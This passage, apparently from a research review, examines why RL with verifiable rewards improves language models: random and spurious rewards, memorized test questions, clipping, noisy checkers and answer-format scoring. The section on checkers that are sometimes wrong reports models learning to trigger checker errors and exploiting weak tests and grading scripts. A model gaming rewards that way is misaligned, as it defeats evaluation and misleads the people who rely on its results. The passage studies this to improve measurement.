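On every task, the model that started ahead also finished ahead, although three of the initial differences were only one to three puzzles in a hundred. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern on GSM8K when it applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The versions more likely to find a correct answer in several tries before reinforcement learning generally remained so afterwards.

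Evidence from more practical tasks is thinner. In *ToolSciVer*, all five models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families improved at checking scientific claims after the same training. *LUMOS* (2026) found that, for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, RLVR beat SFT on mathematics but had no clear advantage on short programming exercises. The paper attributes this to a reward that did not directly measure whether code was correct, so the experiment does not test how OLMo responds to rewards from running programs.

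For software engineering, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified through 20 steps of GRPO. Neither version's score changed much, and according to the paper, 20 steps are too few to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

Agashe and colleagues also tested a skill that a model had barely acquired. They started from a 7B Qwen model with extra pretraining on Q, a rarely used programming language for financial databases. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the test problems, and only 3% of its programs were valid Q. The reward gave partial credit for each test passed. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of its programs were valid, but it solved only 5% of the problems.

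The researchers then placed worked examples before half of the training prompts and gradually removed them. The resulting model solved 26% of the problems when tested without examples. It could learn much more Q than ordinary GRPO had taught it, but it needed to see correct programs, which it almost never wrote by itself.

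## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can also keep the starting model fixed and change the reward, even to one unrelated to whether the answer is correct. If the model improves about as much with that reward as with the true one, information about which answers are correct cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Five rewards on ten models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. Each reward was either 1 or 0, and the model earned a 1 as follows:

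- **True:** for a correct final answer.
- **Majority vote:** for the answer that the untrained model had given most often in 64 attempts, right or wrong.
- **Format:** for putting any answer in a box.
- **Random:** on a coin flip, whatever the model wrote.
- **Incorrect:** for matching the majority answer, using only questions on which the majority was wrong.

The other settings stayed the same, with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Each run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gained:

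| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | – |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the true reward's gain on MATH-500. It even beat the format reward, perhaps because the format reward provides no signal once every answer in a group has a box, while coin flips still give the answers different rewards.

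The probability of the random reward hardly affected the eventual gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues also tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward, or roughly one group per training step.

The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with the true reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with majority votes, but the spurious rewards usually left Llama and OLMo 2 unchanged or made them worse. The large gain from random rewards was therefore mostly specific to Qwen2.5-Math.

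The effect also appeared mostly on older tests. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all ten models, the rewards other than the true one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the true reward did clearly better.

### Training on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang and colleagues kept the true reward but trained on a single mathematics problem. Shao and colleagues repeated this on their ten models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, three fewer than with the full training set. A single problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and number theory that the test covers, so the model must have learned most of it before this training.

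Most models outside the Qwen family did not improve, perhaps partly because of the set-up. Shao and colleagues used the same problem for every model, while Wang and colleagues suggest choosing one to suit each model. Shao and colleagues also left out a term in the original objective that encourages varied answers. Even Qwen2.5-7B reached only 54.8% in their repeat, compared with 71.2% for the model that Wang and colleagues released.

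### Abilities that a prompt can bring out

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no interpreter, so it predicted the code's output itself. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in ordinary language. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. On average across these rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

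Shao and colleagues tested whether the code caused the gains. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the format reward also required answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. However, the incorrect reward worked just as well on MATH-500 with that restriction. Code therefore explains only part of the gains. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models.

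The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was less accurate when it wrote code (40%) than when it answered in words (62%), yet it wrote code in 92% of its answers. Nearly all its improvement came from switching from code to words.

With the true reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then less, as its answers without code became more accurate. Since the two rewards changed the model differently, subtracting the random reward's 21.4-point gain from the true reward's 29.1-point gain does not isolate what the model learned from the true reward.

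The starting score of 49.4% also depends on the prompt. With four other prompts, the untrained model scored between 55.8% and 68.8%. The best prompt was a passage of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, which raised accuracy by 19 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models, as Liu and colleagues had also reported. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score mostly rose to the level the untrained model reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Much of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 can be matched by changing the prompt, without training. It remains puzzling that random rewards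 can move a model towards its better behaviour at all.

### How clipping can turn noise into a push

When a fair coin flip decides each reward, right and wrong answers get the same reward on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Without clipping, upward and downward updates to a token's probability should cancel over many samples. But clipping removes an update when the probability has already moved far enough in that direction, which can leave updates in the opposite direction with nothing to cancel them.

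Suppose the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and a token is equally likely to receive an advantage of +1 or −1. Shao and colleagues use a common token with probability 0.85 and a rare one with probability 0.02 as examples. After some updates on the same batch, the pushes on each token might be as follows:

| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Push if advantage is +1 | Push if advantage is −1 | Average push |
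|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The common token's upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. If the token becomes less likely by chance, clipping helps to restore its probability, but if it becomes more likely, nothing lowers it again. Clipping pushes the rare token's probability down as soon as it passes 0.024. According to Shao and colleagues, this gradually concentrates the model on what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing code, which usually helps. A model with a less useful tendency would gain nothing from the same process.

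To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the software, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update and the ratio stayed at 1. The model did not improve meaningfully on average without clipping, while the clipped runs improved consistently. However, changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, and the runs with clipping switched off varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of the paper but made clipping their main explanation in the February 2026 revision.

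By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had published evidence against it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model on the same data with random rewards and similar settings. The model often improved without clipping, and it got worse in some runs with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

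That calculation is fairly weak evidence because it compares the sizes of the two parts and ignores their direction. Under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while a small push that is always in the same direction can still matter over hundreds of steps. The improvement without clipping is stronger evidence, although the two groups used different training software and prompts.

Both groups found that clipping makes the model's output more predictable. In Chen and colleagues' runs, however, accuracy could rise whether the output became more or less predictable. Clipping can therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do, but it does not seem necessary for random rewards to improve accuracy.

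### Memorized test questions

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining, and that training with any reward made it better at recalling the answers. To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete it word for word. The share of exact completions was:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
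|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Much of each problem was missing, so the model could not have worked out these answers from the text provided. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. The pattern also fits Shao and colleagues' results, in which random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

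Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, which no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. Few answers matched the long decimals exactly, so the reward for an answer $a$ depended on its distance from the reference $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

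where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The model improved steadily with this reward and eventually beat the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the true reward so that better answers received lower rewards.

The experiment shows that a model can learn something from the true reward that it cannot learn from random rewards. The result is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new task differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It requires exact arithmetic with awkward decimals, and the untrained model assigns much lower probabilities to its answers. Wu and colleagues themselves say that tokens in the ten-step problems typically have a probability of about 0.5, which is too low for clipping to favour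 them as it favours common tokens. Random rewards might therefore fail on such problems even if contamination had nothing to do with the earlier gains.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. For Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Qwen was predicting the answers better but the questions worse, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a shortcut to memorized answers.

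To locate the shortcut, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original gave the correct answers. This worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. It hardly worked in Llama. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers.

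This makes it more plausible that recall contributes to the gains, but the method assumes part of that conclusion. Yan and colleagues treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have got some of those questions right because it wrote more code or followed the format better. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which shows no sign of contamination, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute that gain to format and existing ability.

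### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training questions. Their argument starts from how much credit a coin flip takes away from correct answers. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the true reward gives those answers a combined reward, measured from the group mean, of

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right).$$

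With 16 samples, this is 4 if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so a model with fourteen correct answers loses less. Its loss also varies less from group to group, which would explain why stronger models trained more smoothly in their runs.

However, the entire signal is lost in both cases. A stronger model loses less because it had less to learn from the true reward, and the average push towards its correct answers is still zero. The argument can explain why random rewards do little damage to a strong model, but not why the model improves.

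Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama with random rewards and no clipping, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run broke down around step 150, but a run with clipping also improved the model, so random rewards can evidently help outside the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, did not improve when they trained it on difficult AIME problems instead of the original, easier set.

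The distilled Llama result does not rule out the other explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. DeepSeek had published a score of 89.1% for the same model, so the low starting score probably reflects the prompt or the 8,192-token limit. Training may have recovered accuracy that this set-up had suppressed. Chen and colleagues also found no comparable gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they cite as evidence that contamination is not enough to produce one. But that model did improve with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' runs, though only after 100 steps.

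### Two models trained on identical answers

If random rewards help strong models because those models write better answers, two models that train on the same answers should improve equally. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had seen another 5 billion tokens of selected text during mid-training. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. Both versions then trained on each set, with the same coin flips attached to the same answers. The results of 16 runs for each combination were:

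| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from both sets. The number of correct answers in each group was the same for both versions, which weakens the strength explanation, at least in the form that relies on that number. Something about the model itself must also affect how it responds to an update. Contamination cannot be the whole explanation either, because the test problems were new.

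Gains varied widely between runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly the whole average. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each, no more than the earlier version did. The comparison using the later version's answers does not depend on a single run. In that comparison, though, the later version learned from its own answers and the earlier version from another model's, which could account for some of the difference.

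Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the accuracy of a model version from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no training problems to solve or remember, so the best runs must have strengthened some general way of responding to mathematics instructions.

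Even so, random rewards are an unreliable way to train. Eight runs starting from the later version in the table gained 26.8 points on average, and four of them reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 for only three. Random rewards raised the version from the end of pretraining by 4.3 points on average, compared with 79.5 for the true reward.

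No single explanation fits all these results. Random rewards seem to help when a model can already answer in a better way and a small change can make it do so more often. On MATH-500, the better way may be writing code, following the format or recalling a known problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do all three before training. It is still unclear how random rewards make the better behaviour more common, especially without clipping.

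### Checkers that are sometimes wrong

Most real checkers are less accurate than the true reward but more accurate than a coin flip. They can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer.

For random errors, let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average reward is $1-\rho^-$ for a correct answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. The difference,

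$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

determines how strongly training favours correct answers. If a checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7, and learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. For a coin flip, $J$ is 0, so this theory predicts no learning. Qwen2.5-Math's gains show that a model's existing habits can override the prediction.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. The model scored 4.82% before training in that experiment, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model, so much of the improvement probably required little information from the reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although $J$ was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training time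 is limited or a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Systematic errors can do far more damage, because a model can learn to trigger them. In controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

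GRPO makes such an error hard to undo. As with weak unit tests, it reinforces the trick as strongly as correct reasoning. Once every answer contains the word, all the rewards are 1, so GRPO no longer pushes the model towards correct answers.

An error that the model cannot cause at will is usually less harmful. In the same arithmetic tasks, a false positive that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting, according to the survey. False negatives can also change behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

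Different kinds of checker tend to make different errors. Programs that compare mathematics answers with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers, mainly because correct answers can take more forms. Using the R1-style recipe outside mathematics can therefore weaken the reward even when the program works as intended.

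### What has been tested on code and tools

Researchers have tested noisy rewards on short programs. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the score was 20.8 with accurate unit tests. Random errors that reduced $J$ to 0.3 lowered the score to 16.0 when most were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives. Another study found that weak tests in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The model did not learn to exploit the weak tests during 800 steps.

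Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 on MBPP with random rewards. Versions from mid-training sometimes improved, as they had on arithmetic, and true rewards began to produce gains at about the same stage. Random rewards can therefore improve results in programming too, but this experiment used short exercises rather than repairs to a large project over many turns.

The survey found no training studies of checker errors in agentic tasks, only audits of the checkers. In one audit, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. In another, models exploited weaknesses in tool-use grading scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%. These audits show that exploitable errors exist, but not how often training would reinforce them. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

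The comparisons in *ToolRL*, *Tool-N1* and *Search-R1* do not include a random reward, so they don't show how much of each gain would have appeared with one. Adding this control would roughly double the compute for an experiment, because it removes only the final check. The model still has to write its answers and update its weights, and a search engine or code sandbox still has to run during each rollout. The control would take another eight hours for UI-R1 and another four days on 48 GPUs for NousCoder-14B.

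One control run may not be enough, because the spread in Mao and colleagues' results suggests that a single run could show a huge gain or none at all. Eight control runs for NousCoder-14B would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, so small tool-calling models are a more practical place to start. For those models, a format-only reward may be more useful than a random one. ToolRL's prompt requires a layout that the untrained models had not learned, and random rewards might not teach it. A run that rewarded only the layout, and not choosing the right tool or filling in the right values, would show how much of the reported gain came from learning the layout.

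## Re-scoring and re-running released models

Control runs with random or format-only rewards require new training, but two other checks take less compute and need only the released models. Researchers can rescore a model's stored answers with a different grading program, or rerun the model and the model it was trained from under the same conditions.

### How a scoring program finds an answer

A model usually answers a multiple-choice question in several sentences, so a scoring program has to find the chosen letter before comparing it with the answer key. Some programs accept only a letter inside a box, the typesetting command that marks the final answer in many mathematics datasets. OpenAI's simple-evals looks for a line such as "Answer: B". The program that Alibaba released with Qwen2.5-Math also searches the rest of the text for a letter. Programs normally mark an answer wrong if they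 cannot find it.

Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but boxes only half of its answers, right and wrong alike. A scoring program that accepts only boxed answers gives it 40%. If training teaches the model to box every answer and changes nothing else, the score doubles to 80%. Training on mathematics can easily have this effect, because it often rewards only boxed answers.

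### Splitting a gain into answers and format

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Zongye Lyu of Monash University measured how much this matters for seven released pairs, each made up of a public base model and a model trained from it with RLVR, without SFT in between. The base models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Five of the trained models come from SimpleRL-Zoo, one from the same group's SimpleRL-Zero and one from Open-Reasoner-Zero.

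The main tests were three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Every model answered 500 questions from each benchmark under two prompts, only one of which asked for the answer in a box. Lyu scored the same responses with four programs copied from public code and a new one, the fixed reader. The fixed reader accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", on a line by itself, or after "option" or "choice".

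Let $h$ be a public program and $\omega$ the fixed reader. The two measured gains are

$$g_h = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h), \qquad g_\omega = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega),$$

and the format gain and format share are

$$D = g_h - g_\omega, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_h}.$$

To combine several comparisons, Lyu adds up the format gains and divides by the sum of the reported gains.

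On an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor both correctly chose option B. Qwen2.5-7B named B in its final sentence, while the trained model put it in a box, so a program that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. Over all 500 questions, the trained model gains 30.6 points when scored by that program and 9.8 when scored by the fixed reader. The format gain is the difference, 20.8 points, or 68% of the gain under box-only scoring.

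Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably an overestimate. The fixed reader found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Alibaba's program found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, and with it the gain is 1.0 point. With the simple-evals program, the score falls by 1.8 points because the trained model seldom writes an "Answer:" line. The measured change on the same 1,000 responses therefore ranges from a slight loss to a gain of 30 points, depending on how they are scored.

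For the overall result, Lyu kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain and enough readable answers from both models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models, three of which start from Qwen. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the fixed reader, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. This selection may favour programs that exaggerate gains, but including every non-zero gain, positive or negative, still gave a format share of 75%.

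The fixed reader could be biased, so Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written each one. A third model settled disagreements. These readers found some answers that the fixed reader had missed, and those answers were more often correct for the trained models. The format share is 77% by the language models' readings. No person has checked the responses.

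### Where the 82% does not apply

The format gain is close to zero in free-form mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models both boxed about 96% of their readable answers, so a box-only program and the fixed reader measured almost the same gains. Box placement therefore does not explain these models' gains in mathematics.

The result also did not hold for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the model that ByteDance trained from it with DAPO. The format share was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99% of its answers, which left little for training to change. The pair differs from the smaller ones in size, training recipe and developer, so it is unclear which difference matters.

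The 82% also depends on Lyu's choices. Lyu wrote both prompts and applied box-first programs to benchmarks on which the programs' developers do not use them. The format share was 56% on the comparisons scored with Alibaba's program. It was 31% under a third prompt, tried in a pilot on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MMLU, compared with 86% and 88% under the two main prompts. In the pilot, the base model gave no readable answer 45% of the time. Much of the remaining gain came from stating any answer at all, which the fixed reader counts as a gain in answers.

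Every scoring program favors one model over the other in some comparisons. In another pilot, training moved a Llama model's answers outside the places the fixed reader searches. On 100 questions, the fixed reader measured a loss of 19 points, the box-only program measured no change, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's program measured a gain of 5 points. Among the answers the fixed reader could find, accuracy was about the same before and after training.

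Lyu did not break down any published gain. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, while the gains measured with the fixed reader for the same pair were 3.8 and 3.0 points. The questions, prompts and sampling settings differ, so the comparison casts doubt on the published gain but does not provide a corrected figure. Similar doubts could apply widely, because developers obtained at least 13 of 17 comparable results in recent releases by extracting answers from generated text.

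### Starting scores that were too low

A starting model's score can be too low even when the scoring program recognizes every correct answer. In an essay, Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with Alibaba's official figures or with independent measurements. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the causes include unsuitable sampling settings, short limits on answer length and prompts without worked examples.

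*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, but an independent evaluation gave 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gain from training on random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5 and the gain from the true reward falls from 29.1 to 14.2, so the true reward looks more than twice as effective as the random one.

This correction may be too large, because it compares scores from two different set-ups, and the better one might have raised the trained models' scores too. It is unlikely to have raised them by the full 15 points, since that would put the model trained on the true reward at 93%, ten points above Alibaba's own instruct model. The gain from random rewards is probably between 6.5 and 21.4 points.

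A second case is training on a single example. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, says the original paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Independent testing put the starting model at 51.7%, which reduces the gain from about 38 points to 22. This is still a large gain from one problem, so the correction does not undermine the paper's main finding.

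The essay did not involve running the trained models, and it asks developers to release model weights and individual answers so that others can do so.

### Running the models again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran released models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first testing how much scores change when the model stays the same. On AIME 2024, changing only the random seed, which determines what the model samples, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, had an effect of similar size. One model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Two evaluation packages gave identical scores for one model but 22.2% and 17.7% for another.

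The researchers then tested many models with one evaluation package on the same kind of hardware, using settings suited to each model. They ran each AIME exam ten times and MATH-500 three times. Some of the results, with the standard deviation between runs, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before further training** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
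| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, before training** | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
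| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | 77.9 ± 0.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

Most of the reported gains from further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model disappeared on re-evaluation. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the clear exception. FastCuRL did nearly as well on AIME 2024, but less of its gain carried over to the 2025 exam.

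Gains from training base models held up much better. All four trained models in the lower two groups gained 12 to 20 points on MATH-500, far more than the variation between runs. The abstract's conclusion that reinforcement learning brings "only modest improvements" therefore fits the distilled models better than the base models.

Most of the gain reported for SimpleRL-Zoo on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from a low baseline score. In the new runs, the trained model scored close to the 24.0% that Zeng and colleagues had reported, but the base model scored 20.7% instead of 8.6%. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, most of the reported 15-point gain remained.

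Hochlehnert and colleagues also note that Alibaba's instruct models usually matched or beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero was an exception, beating the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B on five of six benchmarks. This comparison helps in choosing a model but does not measure what reinforcement learning added to the base model.

Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute such differences to overfitting, though the same pattern could appear if AIME 2024 questions were in the training data. They found that models fine-tuned on reasoning traces generalized better. Many of those traces came from much stronger models, so the better generalization is largely the advantage of distillation again.

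### What thirty questions can show

AIME has 30 questions in a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model answers each question once and gets about half of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} = 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. A 95% interval around a score of 50% therefore runs from roughly 32% to 68%.

Developers often reduce the noise by sampling many answers to each question, as DeepSeek did. This removes only part of it. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$, $n$ the number of questions and $k$ the number of samples per question. The squared standard error is approximately

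$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{nk}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions. Another set of 30 might have included more geometry or fewer hard problems, and more sampling on the existing set cannot correct for that. The second term comes from randomness in the model's sampling and shrinks as $k$ grows.

Suppose a model answers 30 questions, with a 90% chance of being correct on ten, a 50% chance on another ten and a 10% chance on the rest. The variance between questions is then 0.107, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.143. The standard error is 9.1 points with one sample per question, 6.2 with 16 and 6.0 with 64. The last figure is close to the lower limit for 30 questions, so reducing the error much further requires more questions.

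When two models take the same exam, some of the remaining error cancels because the same questions tend to be hard for both. It does not cancel completely if training helps with only some kinds of problem. In the example above, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of almost 10 points from sampling alone, so even a 15-point lead could be luck.

The ± figures in the table describe the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much. DeepScaleR's 8-point gain on AIME 2024 is more than three times its standard error of 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be sampling luck. SimpleRL-Zoo's 2-point gain from Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is not distinguishable from zero in the new runs. One figure in *A Sober Look* compares average gains with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test and makes some real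 gains look like noise.

None of this covers variation between training runs, which can also be large. Sampling a released model more times does not show whether a second run of the same recipe would have worked as well.

### The same checks on tool calls

A tool call can also give the correct function and arguments in the wrong format. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, give the example of a model that uses the labels "function_name" and "parameters" where the scoring program expects "name" and "arguments". They scored the same outputs twice on 300 BFCL questions, the second time treating such labels as equivalent.

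They applied this to gains from longer prompts, not from training. Instructions derived from a larger model's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.3 points under strict scoring, but by only 3.7 when the scoring accepted either set of labels. For Qwen3-4B, a prompt that specified the expected labels raised the strict score by 20.3 points but lowered the more lenient score by 9.0. The model had learned the labels but chose tools and arguments less well than before.

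Software can also lose a model's function calls before they are scored. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on simple Python calls from BFCL. The model scored 0% with the software settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family and 96% with an adapter made for that model. The adapter also changes the prompt, but when the researchers extracted the calls from the 100 responses that had scored 0%, 92 passed the official check. Most of the failure therefore came from the software that converts text into calls.

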